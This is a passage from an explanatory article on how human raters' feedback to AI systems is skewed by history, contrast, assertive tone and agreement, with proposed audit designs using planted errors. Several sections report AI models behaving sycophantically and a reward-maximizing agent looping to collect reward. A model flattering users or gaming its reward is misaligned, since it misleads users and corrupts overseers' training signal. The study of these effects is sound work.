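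The dog couldn't actually learn. The researchers had programmed all of its movements in advance, and the behaviour parameter was how well it performed in the first two of three episodes:

- A "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares to the goal.
- An "alright" dog avoided the green squares but took a detour.
- A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

Before training began, participants learned which kind of dog they had and saw examples of its behaviour. Every dog took the detour in the third episode, so on the first step of that episode all participants judged the same move from the same square. The only difference was the dog's earlier behaviour.

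| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. The bad group differed clearly from each of the others (p < 0.01), while the alright and good groups did not differ significantly. The evidence that people gave the bad dog a positive reward on average is weaker (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test). Some people punished even the bad dog for the step, which pulled the mean well below the median. The paper doesn't report how many people took part. Participants had both the dog's behaviour and its label, so it is also unclear which they were responding to.

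### Feedback as a comparison with the agent's habits

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people reward an action for being better than what the agent usually does. Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of this, called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from s onward.

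Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 2 points, the detour 6 and the shortest clean route 10, and that a dog always finishes the route it starts. The first step of the detour then has a Q of 6 for every dog, but V depends on the dog's habits. For a bad dog, V is 2 and the advantage is +4. For an alright dog, V is 6 and the advantage is 0. For a good dog, V is 10 and the advantage is −4.

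The same formula describes how praise fades as the dog improves. If a bad dog starts taking the detour half the time, V rises to 4 and the advantage of the detour falls to +2. Once the dog always takes the detour, the advantage is zero. If it then learns the shortest route, the advantage of the detour becomes negative. A trainer who follows the formula will therefore reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it once the dog has learned a better one.

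This explanation fits the bad and good dogs but not the alright one. An alright dog that takes the detour again is doing as well as usual, so its feedback should have been about zero, but it was clearly negative (p < 0.01). The formula also implies that the good dog should get the worst feedback. The alright dog got the worst instead, although that difference could be due to chance. When they designed the experiment, the researchers predicted only that the bad dog would get more positive feedback than the other two, and it did.

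People may compare each step with the goal of the task as well as with the dog's habits. Their instructions were to make the dog fast, and a detour slows it down. They may also have lost patience, because by the third episode the alright dog had taken the same detour twice despite their feedback, whereas the good dog was making its first mistake. An experimenter could test for impatience by varying how many times the alright dog repeats the detour and checking whether feedback becomes more negative with each repetition.

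The finding was a problem for some learning algorithms of the time, such as TAMER, which treated feedback as a fixed score for each action and chose the action with the highest estimated score. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rapid rewards. When they later gave it a single, smaller reward for staying, it moved off, because the small reward had lowered its estimate for staying. Their own algorithm, COACH, treated feedback as an advantage, so any reward made the action more likely. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the kinds of feedback that COACH can interpret, so this is not evidence about ordinary trainers.

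### Reward as a message

A reward can also be a message that an action was correct. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people use rewards as messages or as incentives. A trainer who uses treats as incentives has to make sure that the dog can't earn more by walking in circles than by finishing the task, but one who uses them as messages doesn't.

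In the first experiment, 39 people helped to teach dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Each person rated 24 single steps on a scale from −1 (a shock) to +1 (treats). Each step was taken by a different dog, so participants had no earlier behavior by that dog to consider. One possible loop followed the path for three steps and returned to the start through the garden. The feedback for its six steps added up to +1.20 on average, so a dog that wanted treats would have gained by repeating the loop. Participants also said which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would like. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would gain from repeating.

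People also differed in what they rewarded. One group of 15 rewarded steps towards the house and punished all other steps, while another group of 16 rewarded any step on the path, even in the wrong direction.

In three later experiments, 540 people in total trained programs that did learn from their feedback. Some programs treated the feedback as information about which actions were correct, and people taught these the whole route. Other programs were designed to collect as much reward as possible. These learned to stay on the path, but many kept walking back and forth there to collect more reward instead of entering the house. People did not respond by reducing the rewards for steps along the path. Their teaching made sense for programs that treat feedback as information, but they didn't adapt it for programs that maximize reward.

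Ho and colleagues also used a preprogrammed dog to study how feedback changes as an agent improves. They set the probability that the dog would choose the best step and raised it over several "game days". Participants believed they were teaching the dog, and none gave it the lowest rating for responsiveness. Their estimates of its ability closely followed the true probability (average correlation 0.95), but their estimates of its daily improvement were less accurate (0.44). So trainers do seem to know roughly how good the agent currently is, which is necessary for their feedback to follow the advantage.

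In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row. The reward for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day, but on the day after those seven it was still about 0.43, a little less than verbal praise (0.5). The advantage of an action that the dog always takes is zero, so the formula explains why the rewards shrank but not why they continued. If a reward only means "correct", it makes sense that the rewards continued, but not that they shrank, because the steps were as correct on the last day as on the first.

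Participants may also have got tired. The slider started at "do nothing" for every step, so a tired participant who didn't move it far would have given smaller rewards. Fatigue can't explain MacGlashan and colleagues' result, because all three groups had completed two episodes before the step that mattered.

People who are rewarded or punished also look for a message in it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. Ho and colleagues describe older research in which learners who believed that the teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. Praise for an easy success suggests that the teacher expected little.

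### Ratings after a better or worse agent

In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain history-dependent feedback as a contrast effect, in which a judgment moves away from what came before. Psychologists have found such effects in how people score essays and Olympic performances, among other things.

Ramesh and colleagues ran six trials with 150 people each. Participants watched videos of agents playing Atari games and rated them from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The researchers took the agents from different training checkpoints and classified them by score. Low-skill agents scored 10 percent as high as a top agent, middling ones 40 to 60 percent, and high-skill ones 100 percent. One group saw a low-skill agent, then a middling one, and another saw a high-skill agent, then a middling one. A control group saw two middling agents, and the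 researchers used its ratings of the first for comparison. After the researchers removed people who failed an attention check, 658 remained, with 31 to 41 in each group.

In all three games (Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout), people who had just seen a weak agent rated the middling agent higher than the control group did, and people who had just seen a strong agent rated it lower (p < 0.01 for each comparison). The paper's test statistics imply that the rating of a randomly chosen person from either of these groups would differ from that of a randomly chosen person in the control group in the expected direction 63 to 69 percent of the time, counting ties as half. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

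The control group rated the middling agent in the first video they saw, whereas the other groups rated it second. A general tendency to become stricter or more lenient could therefore have affected the comparison. But that tendency would have shifted both of those groups' ratings in the same direction, and their ratings shifted in opposite directions.

The researchers hid the game score in these trials. When they displayed it in Pong, the effect of having seen a weak agent remained strong (73 percent by the same calculation, p < 0.0001). The effect of having seen a strong agent was 55 percent and no longer significant (p = 0.0687). Showing an objective score therefore didn't remove the contrast, though it may have weakened the effect of having seen a strong agent.

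In two further trials with Pong, Ramesh and colleagues replaced the middling agent with ones from later in training. The effect was still present with an agent from 60 percent of the way through, but not significant with one from 80 percent (p = 0.24). They think people could hardly tell the 80 percent agent from the expert. But both groups' ratings still leaned in the expected direction, so there may have been an effect too small for the trial to detect.

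### How much could skewed feedback harm an agent?

To find out, Ramesh and colleagues simulated a trainer who becomes stricter as the agent improves:

simulated feedback = L(C) × game reward

Here C is the agent's best score so far, and L is a factor that starts at 1 and falls towards zero as C rises, either gently (linearly) or steeply (exponentially). The trainer's strictness could change once, halfway through training, or as often as every time the agent set a new high score. The table gives the agents' average performance at the end of training for some of these combinations.

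| Game | No skew | Gentle, one change | Steep, one change | Steep, at every high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 | −6.8 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 121.9 | 239.7 |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 98 percent, comes from Breakout. A steep decline made the agent worse in every game. But the agent did slightly or much better with a gentle decline and a single change than with unskewed feedback, so skew isn't always harmful.

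Ramesh and colleagues assumed this pattern of skew rather than measuring it. Each participant gave only two ratings, too few to show how strict a trainer becomes over millions of steps. The formula multiplies a reward by a number between 0 and 1, so it can only make the reward smaller. But participants raised their ratings after a weak agent as well as lowering them after a strong one, and in the virtual-dog experiment one group rewarded the same step that another group punished. The simulated agents' learning algorithm also made no allowance for skewed feedback, so the 98 percent is the damage that one assumed skew did to that algorithm, not an estimate of the damage that real trainers do.

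### Bias or teaching?

Ramesh and colleagues interpret the effect of history on feedback as a distortion. The middling agent plays equally well whichever video comes before it, so it should get the same rating. A developer who accepts this would try to remove the effect, for example by randomizing the order of the agents or correcting the ratings statistically.

MacGlashan and colleagues instead see feedback that depends on history as good teaching. Praising the first improvement gives the learner a direction, and withdrawing the praise later pushes it to improve further. A developer who accepts this would leave the feedback unchanged and use an algorithm that treats it as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour.

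Choosing the wrong reading does harm either way. Removing the effect of history from a teacher's feedback discards information about whether the agent is improving. And if a rater gives an agent a low score only because the previous agent was an expert, an algorithm designed for teaching feedback will treat the score as a sign that the agent has got worse, and train it away from behaviour that may have been fine.

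Each experiment fits both readings, so neither shows which is right. Participants in the Atari trials may have thought they were watching one agent at two stages, and so praised a middling performance after a weak one as progress. In the virtual-dog experiment, the detour may simply have looked good to someone who had just watched a dog trample the green squares. Contrast can even explain why the alright dog got negative feedback, since a detour falls short of the goal and there was nothing worse to compare it with. But like the advantage, contrast wrongly implies that the good dog should have got the worst feedback.

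Another possible explanation for the Atari ratings is that people may have perceived the second video accurately and only used the scale differently. The researchers gave no guidelines for using the scale, and someone who has never seen a program play Beam Rider doesn't know what "average" means. The first video gives them some idea.

The bias reading also assumes that a correct rating exists. Ramesh and colleagues call the control group's ratings the ground truth, but these are only the opinions of people who had not yet seen another agent. Some research on language models questions whether raters have stable opinions at all. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people failed to notice 91 percent of the times their stated preference was secretly swapped. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct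 their preferences on the spot from cues in the context. If so, an experimenter can still measure how much the ratings differ between one order and another, but can't say which order produces the right ones.

An experimenter could separate teaching from contrast by showing all evaluators the same two performances but telling them different things about the agents. Some would be told that one agent produced both performances, and others that a new agent produced the second. Within each group, half would be told that their feedback will train the agent they are rating, and half that they are only grading an agent that has finished learning.

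| Who performed first | Use of the feedback | If it is teaching | If it is contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent | Training | Ratings shift | Ratings shift |
| The same agent | Grade only | No shift | Ratings shift |
| A different agent | Training | No shift | Ratings shift |
| A different agent | Grade only | No shift | Ratings shift |

If both affect the ratings, the ratings will shift in every row, with the largest shift in the first, and the extra shift there estimates the contribution of teaching. Everyone should see examples of weak, middling and expert play beforehand so they know what the scale means. The groups would also have to be larger than in the Atari trials, because a difference between two shifts has twice the variance of a single shift. Detecting an effect of the same size therefore takes about twice as many people per group.

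There is some evidence that people who rate language models also try to teach them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work in which annotators changed their answers when they believed their answers would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgment to instil norms they wanted the system to have.

### Order effects when people check AI output

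Evidence on how order affects people who judge language models is more indirect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions with a suggested figure for each, and marked the suggestions as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and planted errors similar to those that language models make. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven suggestions, four of them wrong.

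The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven. Workers who had seen three errors rejected slightly more correct suggestions afterwards, but the difference could be chance. The study was large enough to detect a difference in accuracy between workers who had to supply the right figure after rejecting a suggestion (68 percent) and workers who didn't (66 percent), so it would probably have detected a lasting effect of first impressions. It might have missed a brief one, because an effect on only the next table or two would mostly disappear in an average over seven.

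This is consistent with the Atari trials. A worker can look up an emissions figure in the table, whatever the previous suggestion was like, whereas whether an agent's play is "average" or "good" is a matter of opinion. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) notes that in surveys, the wording and order of questions affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts. In its example, annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They found hate speech in 46.6 percent of the tweets when that question came first and in 39.3 percent when it came second.

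The order of the items matters as well as the order of the questions. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, by some of the same researchers as *Bias in the Loop*, found that annotators' judgments change with the order in which they see the items. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator described something like a contrast effect. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that order could also affect raters who score a model's free-form answers for qualities like helpfulness, where they can't look up a correct score.

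Earlier judgments also bias language models, so replacing human raters with them doesn't solve the problem. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 11 models the same items to judge, either alone or after a long run of mostly positive or mostly negative judgments. The models' verdicts moved towards the earlier ones, the reverse of a contrast effect. The shift was small (d = −0.17), but a developer who applied the same contrast correction to human and model judges would make the models' bias worse.

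## Raters who compare and score model answers

Raters who score free-form answers often have to judge both facts and opinions, and an answer's wording can affect both judgments. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found early evidence that people miss more factual errors in confidently worded answers.

The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to write more or less assertively, or in simpler or more complex language. The models answered how-to questions, summarized news articles and wrote product descriptions. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error.

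| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Less assertive | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| More assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simpler language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| More complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The crowdworkers reported about a third as many errors in the assertive answers as in the unassertive ones, while the researchers found about twice as many. Complexity made little difference to the crowdworkers' figures.

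The crowdworkers could check facts and were instructed to use Google or Wikipedia. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two answers and check each answer for seven types of error.

The researchers' own checks are a weak point because they knew the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Their percentages are also consistent with small samples, such as 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 unassertive ones. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers was 22 points for assertive answers and 5 for unassertive ones. The difference between these gaps has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

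The instructions also had unintended effects. A separate group rated the answers for assertiveness and complexity, and tended to rate simpler answers as less assertive. The instruction to be less assertive raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent. The researchers left refusals out of the main comparison, so the remaining unassertive answers may have been responses to easier requests, though including the refusals didn't change the conclusions much. Unassertive answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. An experimenter could avoid these problems by planting the same error in an assertive and an unassertive version of one answer.

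Asking raters about each type of error separately doesn't guarantee separate judgments. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed people an answer to a different prompt. People should have rated the answer as irrelevant but no less factual, yet they marked more factual errors in it. They may have decided the answer was bad and then found other faults to match.

### Agreement with the user

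Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake, without the internet or other ways to check facts. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45 percent of the time.

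The crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so the false answers did not flatter them. Those answers were also unusually polished, because a reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how well non-experts resist a persuasive falsehood than about how much people like agreement.

Experiments in which people discuss their own views come closer to measuring the effect of flattery. In the 2025 paper *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9 percent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. The difference was the same in hypothetical and live conversations. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

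In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic system 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

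When a study compares only two or three versions of an assistant, it is hard to tell whether people reward flattery or punish its absence. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four: objective, baseline, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic. Participants gave the objective version an average of 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But the baseline did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version in respect, satisfaction or trust, so extra flattery brought no clear benefit. The objective version was also more likely than the baseline to make people less confident in their opinions, which may be why they disliked it.

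The outcomes in these three studies, such as quality and respect, have no correct value that a participant could look up. The studies show that people like agreement, but not that agreement makes them miss errors.

### Length and expressed uncertainty

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether length and wording change how likely people think an answer is to be correct. They had language models explain their answers to quiz questions in nine ways, combining three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

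179 people each estimated the probability that the model was right on 40 questions. They saw only one version of each explanation. They were told not to look up the answers to trivia questions. The other questions were multiple-choice and too specialized for most of them. When people rejected the model's answer to one of these, their own choice was right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the answer they rejected.

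People were more confident in an answer when the model sounded surer and when its explanation was long rather than short. The Bayes factor for the first effect was above 100, meaning that the data were over 100 times more probable if the effect existed than if it didn't. The Bayes factor for explanation length was 25.

But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In signal detection terms, length shifted people's criterion but left their sensitivity about the same.

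The effect of the certainty wording is harder to interpret because models prompted to sound unsure also added made-up reasons for doubt. One long explanation raised the possibility that two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions, then correctly concluded that they have the same velocity. The nine-word versions avoid this problem because they contain no reasoning.

A model's confidence, stated as a number, can have a similar effect to words. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 63.0 to 69.0 percent and their confidence from 66.7 to 77.7, so they overestimated their accuracy by about 9 points. When the model also stated its confidence, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 62.4 to 69.9 percent, but confidence rose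 from 68.5 to 84.5, an overestimate of nearly 15 points.

### How to audit a group of raters

A company can't assume that its own raters respond to style by these amounts, because its tasks, instructions and pay are different. It can measure their responses by adding test pairs to their work. An audit of assertiveness could go as follows:

1. Take prompts from the company's ordinary work and write a correct answer to each. Have an expert confirm that the answer contains no errors, since an accidental one would spoil the comparison.
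2. Rewrite each answer at several levels of assertiveness, keeping its facts, order and length the same. People outside the rater group then score the versions from 1 to 5 for assertiveness, and one point on this scale counts as one step. They should also check that the versions seem equally complex and polite.
3. Plant errors in copies of the answers. An answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge might say that it opened in 1934 instead of 1932. Experts should grade the severity of each error beforehand, because a wrong year in a history answer matters less than a wrong dose in a medical one. Every error should appear at every level of assertiveness.
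4. Combine the answers into pairs so that errors and assertiveness vary independently. Some pairs should differ only in errors, some only in assertiveness and some in both. Randomize which answer appears first.
5. Mix the pairs into ordinary work, with the usual format, pay and instructions. Telling raters to look for errors would change the result. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores depended more on errors if they had just been checking for them. The audit also has to look natural enough that raters don't learn to recognize its items.
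6. Estimate how much weight each rater gives to errors and to assertiveness. Keep the answers with planted errors out of the training data.

Measuring how often raters agree would be easier than planting errors but can't replace it, since raters can agree because they share a bias. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), 77 crowdworkers rated chatbot responses for readability and coherence. Some first saw a standard response with a score of 100. Their ratings were closer to 100 and generally more consistent with each other than those of workers who saw no standard.

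### Three steps of assertiveness for one error

Suppose an audit finds that a typical rater follows this rule:

P(choose A) = σ(1.2 × fewer errors + 0.4 × extra steps of assertiveness)

Here "fewer errors" is the number of errors in B minus the number in A, with all errors equally severe, and "extra steps" is A's assertiveness minus B's. The function σ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. If A has one error fewer than B, the rater's choice depends on how much more assertive B is:

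| B's extra steps of assertiveness | Total inside σ | Chance of choosing A, the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | −0.4 | 40% |

Three steps of assertiveness offset one error, because 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If one answer has an extra error but is three steps more assertive, the raters' labels contain no information about which answer is better, however many the company collects. If it is four steps more assertive, collecting more labels makes the company more confident that the worse answer is better.

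The ratio of the two weights shows how a rater trades accuracy for style, and their size shows how consistent the rater is. A rater with weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for style also lets three steps in assertiveness cancel an error, but chooses the more accurate of two equally assertive answers only 65 percent of the time. This rater may just be careless. If both weights are 0.6, a single step cancels an error, which is a more serious problem for training.

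Measuring one rater's weights takes many pairs. If a rater judges 40 pairs that differ only by two steps of assertiveness, an estimate of 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.34, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. A multilevel model can improve this estimate by using the other raters' results. The average for a large group is much more precise if the audit uses enough different answers.

The weights don't show whether raters who choose an assertive answer notice its error and like the tone enough to overlook it, or whether the tone stops them from noticing. The experimenter can separate these explanations with pairs in which both answers are equally assertive, so that any liking for the tone cancels out. If raters choose the better answer 77 percent of the time when both are hedged but only 60 percent when both are assertive, the tone is probably stopping them from noticing errors.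 If the rate is 77 percent in both cases, the tone isn't having that effect.

### What to do about the bias

If assertiveness makes raters miss errors, the company should change how they work. It could train them with examples of confident mistakes, give them more time, or have someone else check the facts first. It then has to repeat the audit with new pairs, because raters may have learned only to distrust the answers in the old ones.

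If raters differ widely, the company can give more influence to those who put more weight on errors relative to style. This does little when raters have nearly the same weights. It can also discount raters whose tastes are unusual but reasonable, and the weights are uncertain enough that the company could discount some raters by chance.

If raters notice errors but share a liking for assertive answers, the company can correct the reward model:

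corrected reward = reward − k × steps of assertiveness

It is better to measure k by running the audit's pairs through the reward model than to set it to 0.4, the raters' average weight, because a reward model can exaggerate its raters' habits. If the reward rises by 0.7 for each step in assertiveness when the facts stay the same, k should be 0.7. The company also needs a reliable way to score the assertiveness of new answers. If the correction is too large, training will push the model to hedge claims it reliably gets right.

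Subtracting a bonus for style can't recover information missing from the labels. If the bridge answer's tone led raters to miss its wrong year, the corrected reward model still has no basis for scoring the correct year, 1932, higher.

### Audits that only inspect existing labels

A company could avoid the cost of writing pairs by analysing the labels it already has. In July 2026, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. They looked for choices that conflict with choices in similar cases. For each of 160,800 comparisons in the training data, they found the 15 with the most similar prompts and showed them to a language model one at a time as examples. They then measured how much each example changed the model's prediction:

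shift = log P(human choice, given the example) − log P(human choice)

A large negative shift means that the similar case points towards the opposite choice. The researchers averaged the shifts for each comparison and flagged the 8,500 comparisons whose averages were most unusual among similar cases. They paired each one with the similar case that contradicted it most and used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge whether the two labels were inconsistent.

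Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 41 percent of the pairs. It attributed the contradiction to the flagged comparison in 32.4 percent of cases, compared with 14.9 percent for comparisons chosen at random. In some flagged cases, the rater had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. Repairing the labels and retraining a model raised its accuracy at predicting the human choices in the original test data from 68.45 to 68.96 percent.

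This method can search a huge dataset for individual labels worth rechecking, which an audit with planted errors can't do. But no new human annotator checked the results, and the verdicts depend heavily on which model is the judge. When the researchers gave flagged pairs from the test data to three models from different companies, all three agreed on only 48 percent of them.

An audit of existing labels also can't establish why raters made their mistakes. In a second dataset, HelpSteer2, Song and colleagues looked for top-rated answers that shared a flaw with a similar, low-rated answer. Such contradictions appeared in 18 of 70 pairs flagged by their method and 4 of 70 unflagged pairs. They suggest that raters favour fluent, well-formatted answers even when these contain invented facts. An experimenter could test this plausible explanation by planting the same invented fact in a fluent answer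 and a clumsy one.

Existing labels can be interpreted in very different ways, as the evidence on agreement with users shows. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, then estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices with the others held constant. A single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by up to about 6 percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

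In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied when people prefer answers that agree with the user. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters preferred the answer that agreed more in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Much of the apparent preference for agreement in this dataset could therefore be a preference for correct answers.

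Other datasets gave different results. The gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, but it looks weak partly because so many pairs were tied. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is about 0.36 units of reward, nearly as much as a step of assertiveness in the invented example. Some of this reward may be deserved, because the more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more useful. An experimenter can keep clarity and usefulness the same by writing agreeing and disagreeing answers to the same claims, some valid and some invalid.

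### Could distress change what raters prefer?

An experiment is even more necessary when the suspected cause doesn't appear in the data at all. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge emotions immediately, validate unconditionally, and delay practical advice. If so, companies may be training chatbots on the preferences of distressed people.

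This is an untested hypothesis. The paper cites evidence of strain among content moderators and safety labellers, but says there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers for RLHF. It also proposes a pilot study of how models respond to distressed users, but acknowledges that the study would show only whether its measures of emotional style work, because a model's warm style could have many other causes.

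Matched pairs could test the hypothesis directly. One answer in each pair would validate the user's feelings at length before giving advice, and the other would give the same advice sooner. The experimenter would randomly assign raters to judge the pairs after either a neutral session or a session of distressing material that is already part of their job. If the hypothesis is right, raters who have just seen distressing material will choose the validating answer more often than the other raters when the user is distressed, but not when the user asks for neutral information. A difference on neutral questions would suggest a more general effect, such as tiredness. The experiment would need ethical review and support for the raters. It would test only the effect of a recent session, whereas the paper is mainly about strain that lasts for weeks or months.

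An experiment would need far fewer judgments to detect the effect of strain than a search through existing labels. In one of the paper's illustrative cases, strain raises the probability of a choice by 15 percentage points and affects a fifth of the labels. If the probability is otherwise 50 percent, the experiment would compare 65 percent with 50, which takes about 170 judgments per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Across the whole dataset, the probability rises only to 53 percent, and the same chance of detection takes about 4,350 judgments per group.

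Both numbers assume independent judgments, which is unrealistic if raters share working conditions. If n people work in each team and their responses have a correlation of ρ, the useful sample size shrinks by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

In the paper's example, with teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The experimenter should therefore assign individuals within each team to the two kinds of session, instead of assigning whole teams.

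### When is a liking for style legitimate?

All of this assumes that the company knows which preferences are mistakes. Marking a wrong date as correct is a mistake, but liking a confident answer may not be.

Raters' instructions determine whether being influenced by tone is a mistake. Hosking and colleagues asked one group to mark factual errors and another to score answers by whatever criteria they thought important. The second group's overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. These scores may fairly reflect what people like, since the instructions allowed raters to consider tone. The first group's instructions did not, so if an assertive tone led them to report fewer errors, that was a mistake.

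When raters choose an answer overall, the company can test whether they would stand by their choice after learning about the error. It can repeat the audit with other raters and mark the planted errors in the text. Suppose the weight on errors then rises from 1.2 to 3.0, while the weight on assertiveness stays at 0.4. An answer now needs 7.5 steps of assertiveness to offset an error instead of three, so most of the original trade-off came from errors that raters had missed or underestimated. If the weights hardly change, raters do consider the tone worth an error of that severity. The company may still decide that accuracy matters more, but it would then be overruling the raters' informed preference.

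Preferring confident wording can also be sensible if a model sounds confident when it is likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. When they analysed only the cases where the two happened to match, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An audit deliberately breaks the link between confident wording and accuracy, so a rater may seem biased for using a clue that works in everyday life. The company should check whether its model's assertiveness predicts accuracy before training raters to ignore it.

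A preference for agreement also raises the question of whose interests count. Someone who wants to feel understood may have good reason to choose a sycophantic chatbot, though the appeal of warmth can fade within weeks. But a reward model trained on that person's ratings also affects the answers other people get, including those who want to know whether their business plan will fail. A company could collect preferences separately for companionship and advice, so that a legitimate preference in one does less harm in the other.

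Some raters may have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. A company can detect this inconsistency by showing raters some of the same pairs a few weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order. If a rater often picks a different answer the second time, the company has learned little about what that person wants and should be wary of treating the original label as a preference or an error.

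## What airport screening shows about testing inspectors with planted threats

Airports have been adding test items to inspectors' ordinary work for at least two decades. Screeners look at X-ray images of baggage and decide which bags need a search. Software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to an image and records whether the screener notices. This technique, called threat image projection (TIP), has produced more data than any of the experiments described so far.

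TIP does not use a parametrized agent, because only the images vary and they do not respond to the screener. Screeners are not evaluators, because they judge luggage instead of AI systems. But like many overseers, they search a long series of mostly harmless items for a rare dangerous one, so their results are a useful guide to how well planted faults work in everyday use.

### From a fictional weapon to a stored result

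Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how TIP worked at one European airport:

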